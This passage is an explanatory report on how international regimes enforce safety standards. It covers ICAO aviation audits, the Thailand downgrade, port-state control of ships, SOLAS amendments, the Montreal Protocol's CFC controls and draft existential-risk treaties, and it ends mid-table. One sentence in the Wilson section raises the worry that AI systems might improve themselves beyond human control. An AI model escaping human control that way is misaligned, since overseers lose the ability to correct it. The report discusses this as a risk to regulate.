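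Governments would give up less by being more open than by accepting binding technical limits. When the 2026 meeting began, only 12 parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website. The IAEA publishes the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects.

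## Aircraft and ships

Unlike nuclear power plants, airlines depend on other countries' consent, because they can earn money from a foreign route only if the other country lets their aircraft land. Most merchant ships depend on foreign ports in the same way. Receiving states can therefore insist on a common minimum standard and turn away aircraft and ships that fall below it. Much of the enforcement comes from the risk of being turned away, because the United Nations agencies that write the aviation and shipping rules cannot punish anyone.

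### What the Chicago Convention requires

Governments agreed on the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members. Article 37 commits them to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. It also gives ICAO the task of adopting standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. A new standard needs a two-thirds vote in ICAO's Council, and it takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove.

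Every aircraft on an international flight carries a certificate of airworthiness from the state where it is registered. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other states must recognise this certificate and the crew's licences if the rules for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. This condition guards against careless certifiers, which make mutual recognition risky. It also acts as a sanction, because other states no longer have to recognise certificates from a state that falls below the minimum.

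Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard, but the state must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has just amended the standard. ICAO then informs all other states. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft or licence that does not meet a standard must carry a note of the defect, and can be used abroad only with the permission of the states concerned. Notification depends on governments knowing where their own rules and practices differ from the standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* found that over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences.

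### Thailand loses and regains its rating

ICAO began its current audit programme in 1999. For audits between 2022 and 2024, it used 790 questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing and inspections. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that auditors judge it to have answered satisfactorily.

Auditors can also identify a significant safety concern, which ICAO marks with a red flag on its website. ICAO said in a statement quoted in JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) that such a concern means the state is not supervising aviation well enough. It does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

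ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. Asian Aviation's *CAAT*, an article about the country's civil aviation authority, gives the score as 33.53%. ICAO warned the government in March, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO issued a red flag on 18 June. In October, Thailand replaced the department responsible with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT).

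The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments of countries whose airlines serve the United States or want to. It places a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards, and in Category 2 otherwise. When it downgraded Malaysia, the FAA (2019) explained that Category 2 can mean, for example, that a regulator lacks technical expertise, trained staff, good records or adequate inspections. Because the FAA rates regulators, it doesn't have to examine every foreign airline. A recent proposal for AI would certify jurisdictions in a similar way.

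The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. This meant Thai airlines could keep existing services to the United States but not add new ones, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* (2015). They had no such services at the time, because Thai Airways had ended its last one in late October. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) says the downgrade also barred new code-share services, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight. It attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems in certifying the transport of hazardous goods.

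The EU instead publishes a list of banned airlines. The list can cover a single airline or every airline that a state has certified, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007. The EU reviewed Thailand's case in December 2015 and decided against a ban, so three authorities responded to the same country's case in three different ways.

Thailand received help as well as penalties. In December 2016, ICAO's secretary general and Thailand's prime minister agreed to speed up their cooperation on the safety concern (ICAO, 2016). The new regulator made airlines reapply for their operating certificates, and in September 2017 it barred airlines that had not yet passed from flying abroad. CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* records that ICAO removed the red flag after a committee meeting on 6 October. Thailand's overall score was still only 41.11% at that point, because the red flag had concerned airline certification,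 not the whole system.

The American rating took much longer to recover. According to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), by Thailand's regulator CAAT, the FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and identified 36 shortcomings. The FAA agreed in March 2025 that Thailand had corrected them all, and restored Category 1 on 22 April. An ICAO audit that August and September gave Thailand a score of 88.03%, according to the country's own paper for ICAO.

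Thailand clearly built a better regulator, but how much the loss of access contributed is less clear. Its airlines had little American business to protect, which may explain why the low US rating lasted more than nine years. Restrictions in nearby markets probably hurt them more. The Government of Thailand's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* says the restored rating also lets airlines expand their routes to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, which suggests other governments pay attention to the FAA's judgement.

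A country-wide rating can be unfair to a careful airline with a weak regulator. It also protects American airlines from new competitors, so a government could be tempted to misuse it. The ICAO standards limit this temptation because they apply to every country, although the FAA itself decides which countries meet them.

### Better laws and weaker enforcement

The average score of the 159 states in ICAO's comparison rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. By April 2026 the global average was 70.4%, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). These averages combine states' laws with what their inspectors do. The table shows separately how states score on having an adequate aviation law and on resolving the safety problems they find.

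| ICAO region | Law, 2014 | Law, 2024 | Resolving problems, 2014 | Resolving problems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 78.9% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| South America | 80.5% | 78.3% | 65.1% | 63.9% |
| Middle East | 74.9% | 83.7% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.7% | 69.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 80.1% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
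| Eastern and Southern Africa | 58.8% | 73.5% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| Western and Central Africa | 67.9% | 82.6% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central Africa now scores within two points of Europe on aviation law, but only about half as high on resolving problems. A parliament can adopt a model law in one session, whereas enforcement requires inspectors who won't leave for better-paid airline jobs. The common standard has therefore brought the regions' laws closer together than their levels of protection.

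The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Thailand's fell from 66.08% to 61.60% in 2022 only because ICAO changed its questions. A special mission to check a state's corrections can raise its score quickly, as when Nigeria's rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in 2026, but the mission does not re-examine everything that was satisfactory before. Among states fully audited more than once in the decade to 2024, ICAO counted 50 improvements, averaging about 21 points, and 39 declines, averaging about 15.

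ICAO cannot visit often enough to keep every audit result current. By the end of 2024, it had never audited six of its 193 members, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. *USOAP Insight* (Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICAO's teams carried out 20 audits and other activities in 2025 and postponed 7. They identified 2,862 shortcomings and closed 985. ICAO is considering whether audit results should expire after a certain number of years.

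### Do audits prevent crashes?

ICAO's main evidence is a graph of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It compares the actual number with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to each year's traffic. The projection rises because traffic grew greatly, but the actual number fell. ICAO credits its audits and other causes, such as better technology.

This comparison shows that flying became much safer, but it doesn't show that audits were the reason. Over the same decades, aircraft also got systems that warn pilots of high ground and nearby traffic, and countries with good regulators benefited from them too. A stronger test would compare airlines before and after their country's downgrade with similar airlines elsewhere.

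Even with that test, an effect would be hard to detect, because fatal accidents are so rare. If a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per 5 million flights, they would average one such accident every 25 years. Researchers could watch for a decade and see no accident, whether or not better oversight had halved the rate. They would have to pool data from many countries or use lesser incidents, which careful regulators record more fully than careless ones.

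### Why shipowners can choose their regulator

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state, which is mainly responsible for the ship's safety wherever it sails. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and several other countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Critics call these flags of convenience.

An open registry competes for shipowners, who can switch registries by filing paperwork. Suppose it earns $20,000 a year from a ship, and strict supervision would cost the owner an extra $100,000. If the owner would leave over this, the registry would lose its whole fee by being strict. Lax supervision does it little harm, because the ship may never come near its coast. Many flag states also delegate surveys to private classification societies, whose customers are the shipowners, so a surveyor who fails too many ships may lose business.

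The *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but had not certified the ship. The public outcry led to a stronger inspection agreement, according to the *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* by the ports association IAPH. Fourteen European countries adopted the agreement in January 1982.

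### Inspecting ships in port

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), port authorities coordinate port-state control, which means checking foreign ships against international rules on safety, pollution and crew conditions. The agreement was voluntary, but the EU later issued a directive with binding inspection rules based on it, according to Council of the EU documents. Its members now include Canada and most European coastal states. The group suspended Russia in May 2022.

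An inspector normally accepts the ship's certificates as proof that it meets the standard. But *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, says that if there are "clear grounds" to believe the ship does not match its certificates, the port state can detain it until it can sail without danger to those on board. The owner then pays for repairs and loses income while the ship is idle. For repeated or serious failures, the Paris authorities can ban a ship from all their ports.

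The Paris text, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1996), forbids "more favourable treatment" of ships from states outside a treaty. A flag state can decline to join, but its ships must still meet the treaty's standards to use the ports the text covers.

Inspectors cannot examine every ship thoroughly, so a shared database gives each ship a risk profile that determines the priority, scope and timing of its next inspection, as Compendium Coast and Sea (2018) describes. High-risk ships face an inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships only every two or three years. To qualify as low-risk, a ship must, among other things, fly a flag with a good inspection record. A strict registry can therefore offer owners fewer delays in port.

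### Detentions and the flag rankings

Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60% of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. The report also ranks flags with at least 30 inspections by their detentions over three years, placing 40 on the white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list.

The ranking allows for chance, because one unlucky detention matters more for a small fleet. It starts from an allowance of 7 detentions per 100 inspections. For a flag with N inspections, the limits for the white and black lists are

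0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)).

Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections. A 7% detention rate would have meant 401. By this formula, Panama qualified for the white list because it had no more than 369 detentions. More than 433 would have put it on the black list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
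| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Russia | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, so open registries are not necessarily dangerous. But the white list is fairly generous. Its 7% allowance is well above the 4.18% of inspections that led to detention in 2025, so Panama can qualify with a worse-than-average record. The Paris authorities plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

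The ten blacklisted flags accounted for about 5% of inspections in those three years and about 20% of detentions. This is good evidence that flags differ greatly, even though inspectors select risky ships, so the rates do not describe whole fleets. This selection also makes regions hard to compare. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea, which has its own inspection agreement.

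It is less clear whether ships have become safer. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* counted 14 flags on the black list for 2018, and by 2025 there were 10. But the detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. The Paris MoU authorities found no single type of defect that explains the rise and fear that standards are slipping. Stricter inspectors or better targeting would also raise the rate, while the shorter black list may partly reflect owners moving poor ships to other flags.

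### How the safety convention stays current

Port inspectors need rules that keep up with changes in ships, and the main source of those rules is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* dates the first version to 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever reached that threshold, mainly because so many governments had to act.

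The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. Its amendment article, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces in a schedule, sets out these steps:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. All parties may take part in the committee, whether or not they belong to the IMO. At least a third of them must be present, and two-thirds of those voting must agree.
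3. The IMO sends the adopted text to every party. They have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the committee so decides.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. A party may still give itself up to a year of extra time.

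With 150 parties, the old rule required 100 governments to send an acceptance. Under the new rule, an amendment takes effect unless 51 governments send an objection, or fewer if they have very large fleets. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The same organisation amended the same kind of rules before and after the change, so the new procedure is the most likely reason for the improvement.

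If a government objects to an amendment, its ships may have trouble in foreign ports, because states that have accepted the amendment need not recognise the ships' certificates on the matters that the new rule covers. By contrast, countries could have ignored the nuclear amendment that Switzerland proposed without losing any business.

Tacit acceptance has limits. Changes to the main articles still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. New rules on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships built later, so older ships can stay in service with their old designs. Because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of world tonnage, they would need few allies to block an amendment disliked by the shipowners who register with them.

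### Tankers that stay away from the inspectors

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil and the services that support it. Traders responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. Some of these ships sail under a false flag, claiming registration in a country that has no record of them. They may carry certificates from a website that poses as a national registry.

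The number of ships the EU bars from its ports for such trade grew from 27 in June 2024 to 557 in October 2025. This counts only the ships the EU has identified, not the whole fleet, but the increase shows how quickly the problem gained governments' attention. A port ban has little effect on a tanker that loads in Russia, unloads in Asia and only passes Europe on the way.

The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships may be substandard and may pass its members' coasts without calling at port, which puts them outside its inspection system. It says false flags and fraudulent certificates are a challenge that requires global cooperation. Its detention figures count only the ships that inspectors boarded, so they can't be used to judge the condition of these tankers.

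Stopping a ship at sea is much harder than detaining it in port. Foreign ships generally have a right of passage through territorial waters and international straits, and coastal states have only limited powers to interfere. A ship without nationality has less protection. In April 2025, Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala* on its way to a Russian port because it had no valid flag. Stopping ships at sea also carries a greater risk of a military clash than detaining them in port. When Estonia tried to check another tanker, the *Jaguar*, in May, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace.

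### When refusing entry works

A market-access condition works only on activities that need access to that market. An airline flying to New York has to land there, but a tanker sailing from the Baltic to India can pass Rotterdam without stopping. The more easily a business can reach its customers by another route, the less such a condition achieves.

The receiving state must also be able to refuse a ship or aircraft, which requires the legal right, a way to tell genuine certificates from forged ones, and a willingness to accept the consequences. Refusal can itself be dangerous. In November 2002 Spain ordered the damaged tanker *Prestige* away from its coast instead of giving it shelter. The ship broke up offshore, and its oil still polluted the Spanish coast.

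Finally, enough large markets must take part. Suppose ports that enforce the standard receive 40% of the world's cargoes, and a ship makes ten voyages a year. If it took cargoes at random, its chance of avoiding those ports all year would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so nearly every owner would have to maintain a sound ship. But owners can send their good ships to the strict ports and keep the bad ones on the remaining routes, which carry 60% of the cargoes.

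Adding more ports to the agreement leaves fewer such routes, and the ozone treaty limits trade with non-parties for a similar reason. This is harder with Russian oil because its largest buyers since 2022, India and China, gain from cheap supplies and have not joined the Western sanctions. Both countries inspect foreign ships under other regional agreements, so they could detain unsafe tankers without adopting the sanctions. But doing so would delay their own oil deliveries, while much of the benefit would go to the countries whose coasts the tankers pass.

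## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts ozone-depleting chemicals and trade with countries outside the treaty. The trade restrictions address the risk that a chemical company could go on making refrigerants in those countries. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a 99.5% phase-out of ozone-depleting substances.

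The best known of these substances are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are cheap, stable and do not burn. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) explains that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

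CFC-11, a common CFC, stays in the air for about 50 years, long enough for winds to spread it around the world. A tonne from Brazil does as much harm as a tonne from Belgium, and the worst damage is over Antarctica, where hardly anyone used CFCs. The ozone layer, like the climate, therefore follows the sum rule much more closely than the weakest-link rule. Negotiators could start with the largest users and bring in the others later, provided that production did not move to countries that had not yet joined.

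### From a freeze to a ban

Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Less than two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) then limited five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. It defines a country's consumption as

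consumption = production + imports − exports.

A country cannot meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the same amount. The treaty also weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys and limits the weighted total for each group of gases. This lets a country decide which CFCs to cut first.

| Agreed in | CFC limits for developed countries | CFC limits for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
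| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989; cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 | The same steps, up to ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Complete phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Still 2010 |

CFCs last so long that halving their consumption would only have slowed the buildup of chlorine in the stratosphere. But the 1987 treaty required the parties to review its limits at least every four years in light of new science and technology, and they set up expert panels for this purpose. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports which substitutes work and what they cost. Many members of the technology panel have come from industry, so they know the technology well, but their employers may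 profit from their advice.

The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through a procedure called adjustment. A government must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision binds all parties six months after the United Nations notifies them, without their needing to ratify it. For example, the adjustments of 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996.

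This goes further than tacit acceptance in shipping, because a party cannot opt out of an adjustment by objecting. A country could be bound by a limit it had voted against, and could avoid it only by leaving the treaty. But the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large state would obey one it had opposed.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment ten years later. The other 22, including Iran, Iraq and Algeria, have no HFC limits under the treaty.

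### Extra time and money for developing countries

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year delay each step by ten years. Developing countries then accounted for only around 15% of world consumption, so the delay did little immediate harm. But China and India, which planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, both stayed out. They wanted rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, to pay for the change.

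At the London meeting of 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying with the Protocol. For instance, if a refrigerator factory spends $3 million converting to another coolant and saves $1 million on materials, the Fund can cover the remaining $2 million. Developed and developing countries have an equal number of seats on its executive committee. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, the committee works through the World Bank, three United Nations agencies and individual donor governments. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

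The Fund's budget for 2027–2029 is much smaller than its experts had recommended. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* gives the technology panel's estimate of the need as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure and 28% less than the $965 million for 2024–2026.

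Countries in breach have also received time and money. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other parties kept it in the treaty but restricted its CFC exports. As an industrialised country, Russia was not eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund, but foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories. It ended production in 2000, almost five years late.

Having two timetables created an opportunity for smugglers. After 1996, American garages refilling old cars' air conditioners could buy only recycled or stockpiled CFCs, while factories in China and India could legally produce them for domestic use. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year, often labelled as recycled. In response, a 1997 amendment required each party to license imports and exports.

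### Trade restrictions or cheap substitutes?

Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Later amendments extended the trade restrictions to other chemicals. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), for example, bans imports from non-parties of methyl bromide, a pesticide. A non-party can avoid these measures if it shows that it meets the treaty's limits.

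Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions changed the incentive to join. Without them, a country that stayed out would have benefited from the restored ozone layer without contributing, and would have taken over the business that the parties had given up. The restrictions closed off much of that business. Parties had good reason to apply the restrictions, which protected their own industries and kept production from moving abroad.

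The effect depends on how many others have joined. Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 5 units and that its own cuts bring it 2 units of benefit. Staying out would cost it 10 units if every other country were a party, and proportionately less if the parties accounted for only a share s of world trade. The country gains by joining if

2 + 10s > 5, so s must exceed 30%.

Countries prefer to join only above this tipping point. The treaty reduced the risk of joining too early, because it entered into force only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By then, in Barrett's account, the parties made up a large enough market to draw in the others.

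The rival explanation is that cutting CFCs was simply a good deal. In 1988 the US government estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, produced about a quarter. CFCs earned DuPont little profit, and it could hope to sell substitutes at higher prices once governments restricted CFCs. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler compared countries' emission cuts in the late 1980s, before the first limits took effect. The pattern was consistent with countries acting in their own interest, so Murdoch and Sandler doubted that the treaty had caused these early cuts.

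The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. If a new coolant lowers the cost of cutting from 5 units to 3, the tipping point in the example falls from 30% to 10%. If the cost falls below 2, countries will act without any treaty. Self-interest explains well why the United States moved first, but it is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992 after its manufacturers had begun to worry about losing foreign markets.

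Taiwan is an even better test of whether the trade restrictions work without funding. It cannot join the Protocol, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it gets nothing from the Fund. It still followed the strict timetable for developed countries, largely to protect its exports from the restrictions. But the restrictions weren't enough to persuade China and India to join before the Fund existed. Since nearly every country eventually joined, the parties seldom had to apply the restrictions, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

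### Secret production of CFC-11

By 2010 the phase-out of CFCs was legally complete, apart from a few exemptions. Countries report their own production and trade each year, and these reports had shown almost no new CFC-11 since 2006. The gas was still leaking from old foam and equipment, but as those emissions declined, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in 2018 that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that global emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. Leaks from old products could not plausibly explain the increase, so the most likely cause was unreported new production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also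 grown, which pointed to a source in the north, probably in eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the CFC-11 emissions. They used frequent measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from certain directions, the concentration of CFC-11 rose above the background level. The researchers used several computer models of the winds to estimate where the gas in these peaks had come from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

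This estimate had a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the range of 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Rigby and colleagues concluded that eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because the stations that measure CFC-11 often enough were too far from most of Africa, South America, India and western China. Some of the remaining emissions may have come from those regions, or from parts of China that the two stations could not observe.

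The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The group said they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and they did not expect to get caught. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories and tightened enforcement.

In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly the level of 2008–2012. Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma showed a matching fall in emissions from eastern China. The parties never formally found China in breach of the treaty. The timing suggests that public exposure and Chinese enforcement ended most of the illegal production, although foam made in those years will continue to release CFC-11 for decades.

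Scientists detected the extra CFC-11 emissions, but slowly, and not through the treaty's own reporting system. The emissions began around 2012, and scientists published their discovery six years later. The additional 13,000 tonnes a year is only about 0.2% of the CFC-11 already in the air, so they needed several years of data to distinguish it from natural variation. Monitoring stations also cannot measure CFC-11 until it escapes into the air, and most of the CFC-11 in new insulating foam stays there for years.

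Similar gaps remain for other gases. KT Press reports that countries' declared emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, do not match the emissions that scientists infer from measurements of the air.

### When will the ozone layer recover?

WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a full scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their present policies. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says that the full text of the next edition will appear at the end of 2026.

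The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026, unusually strong winds circling the South Pole helped produce the largest hole in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

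Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, tested whether such weather could explain the longer trend. They compared ozone changes at different heights and in different months with the pattern that models predict when chlorine declines. The match was too close for natural variation to be a likely explanation. This is strong evidence that the cuts are working, though it cannot show how much governments would have cut without the treaty.

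The treaty's main loophole is now delaying the recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for products such as plastics. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would escape. The study estimates the resulting delay outside the polar regions at seven years, with a range of 6 to 11, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Feedstock use has meanwhile more than doubled. In November 2026 American scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, having said the late 2060s a year earlier.

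### Why CFCs were easier to control than most hazards

Only a few companies owned the chemical plants needed to make CFCs, so governments could limit production at those plants instead of policing millions of refrigerator owners. The illegal production in China was harder to stop, partly because the buyers were small foam makers spread over many provinces.

CFC-11 has no natural source, and instruments can detect a few parts per trillion in the air, so anyone with a suitable station can check a country's claims from outside its borders. Inspectors would have a much harder time with a hazard that leaves no trace until an accident.

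The cost depended most on whether good substitutes were available. The same treaty, with the same trade measures, required developed countries to end most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. But strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement for treating their soil, and the treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and Californian strawberry growers continued to use the pesticide until 2016. The Protocol still does not limit the use of methyl bromide to kill pests in goods before shipment.

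## Draft treaties covering all emerging technologies

The Montreal Protocol limits only the chemicals on its lists, and the nuclear and shipping treaties are just as specific. A few lawyers and regulation specialists have proposed a single treaty for every technology that could cause a global catastrophe, including those not yet invented. Grant Wilson published a detailed plan for such a treaty in 2013, and the Regulatory Institute has drafted a Convention on Existential Risks. Neither proposal has led to negotiations between governments.

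Both rely on two terms. A global catastrophic risk could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. An existential risk could make humanity extinct or permanently and severely worsen its future.

### Where existing treaties stop

*Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) considers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson worried that tiny machines might copy themselves without limit and that AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control, but he thought only bioengineering posed an immediate danger. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets. According to Wilson, neither laboratory met the highest containment level, BSL-4.

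Wilson found that nanotechnology and AI were almost entirely unregulated at the international level. Several treaties touched on bioengineering, but none required adequate laboratory precautions. The Convention on Biological Diversity obliges parties to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of modified organisms. Wilson thinks this obligation covers a deadly virus in a laboratory, but the Convention has no specific rules on containment, training or monitoring.

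The Cartagena Protocol adds more detail, mostly about trade. Wilson reads it as applying mainly to organisms that cross a border, which excludes most work inside one country's laboratories. If an organism escapes abroad, the state it came from must notify the affected countries, but the notice may come too late. Each government also decides for itself which risks are acceptable, so the United States, Argentina and Canada came to grow genetically modified crops widely while Europe and Japan resisted them. Wilson argues that such differences are unacceptable for a deadly engineered organism, because a single release in any state could harm most of the others.

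The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover accidents in peaceful research. The United States, which has some of the most advanced laboratories, is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity or its Cartagena Protocol.

Wilson also expects regulatory arbitrage. His example is Richard Seed, an American physicist who said he would clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Seed only threatened to move, so his case is weak evidence that scientists do. Wilson's other reason for a global treaty is that states competing to develop a technology may put speed before safety.

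He prefers one treaty to three because the technologies may merge. For instance, a weapon could combine an engineered organism with a nanoparticle that releases it only near people with certain genes. A general treaty could also cover later technologies without new negotiations.

### What Wilson's treaty would require

The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments can or must act against a serious hazard before the science is certain. The United Nations climate convention has a weak version, under which uncertainty should not excuse delay, but Wilson wants a version that requires governments to act. An expert body would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level. If so, every state would have to impose roughly the same measures, and developers could be required to rebut the concern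 before continuing.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, states might have to take precautions against the worst case as long as the cost is modest. Another option is to restrict the technology, for example by stopping scientists from making certain lethal viruses until experts can show that a vaccine would prevent mass deaths.

| Part of the treaty | What Wilson proposes | Model he cites |
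|---|---|---|
| Body of experts | Scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society members who can require permits or impose bans, unless a majority of states overrules them | US Environmental Protection Agency |
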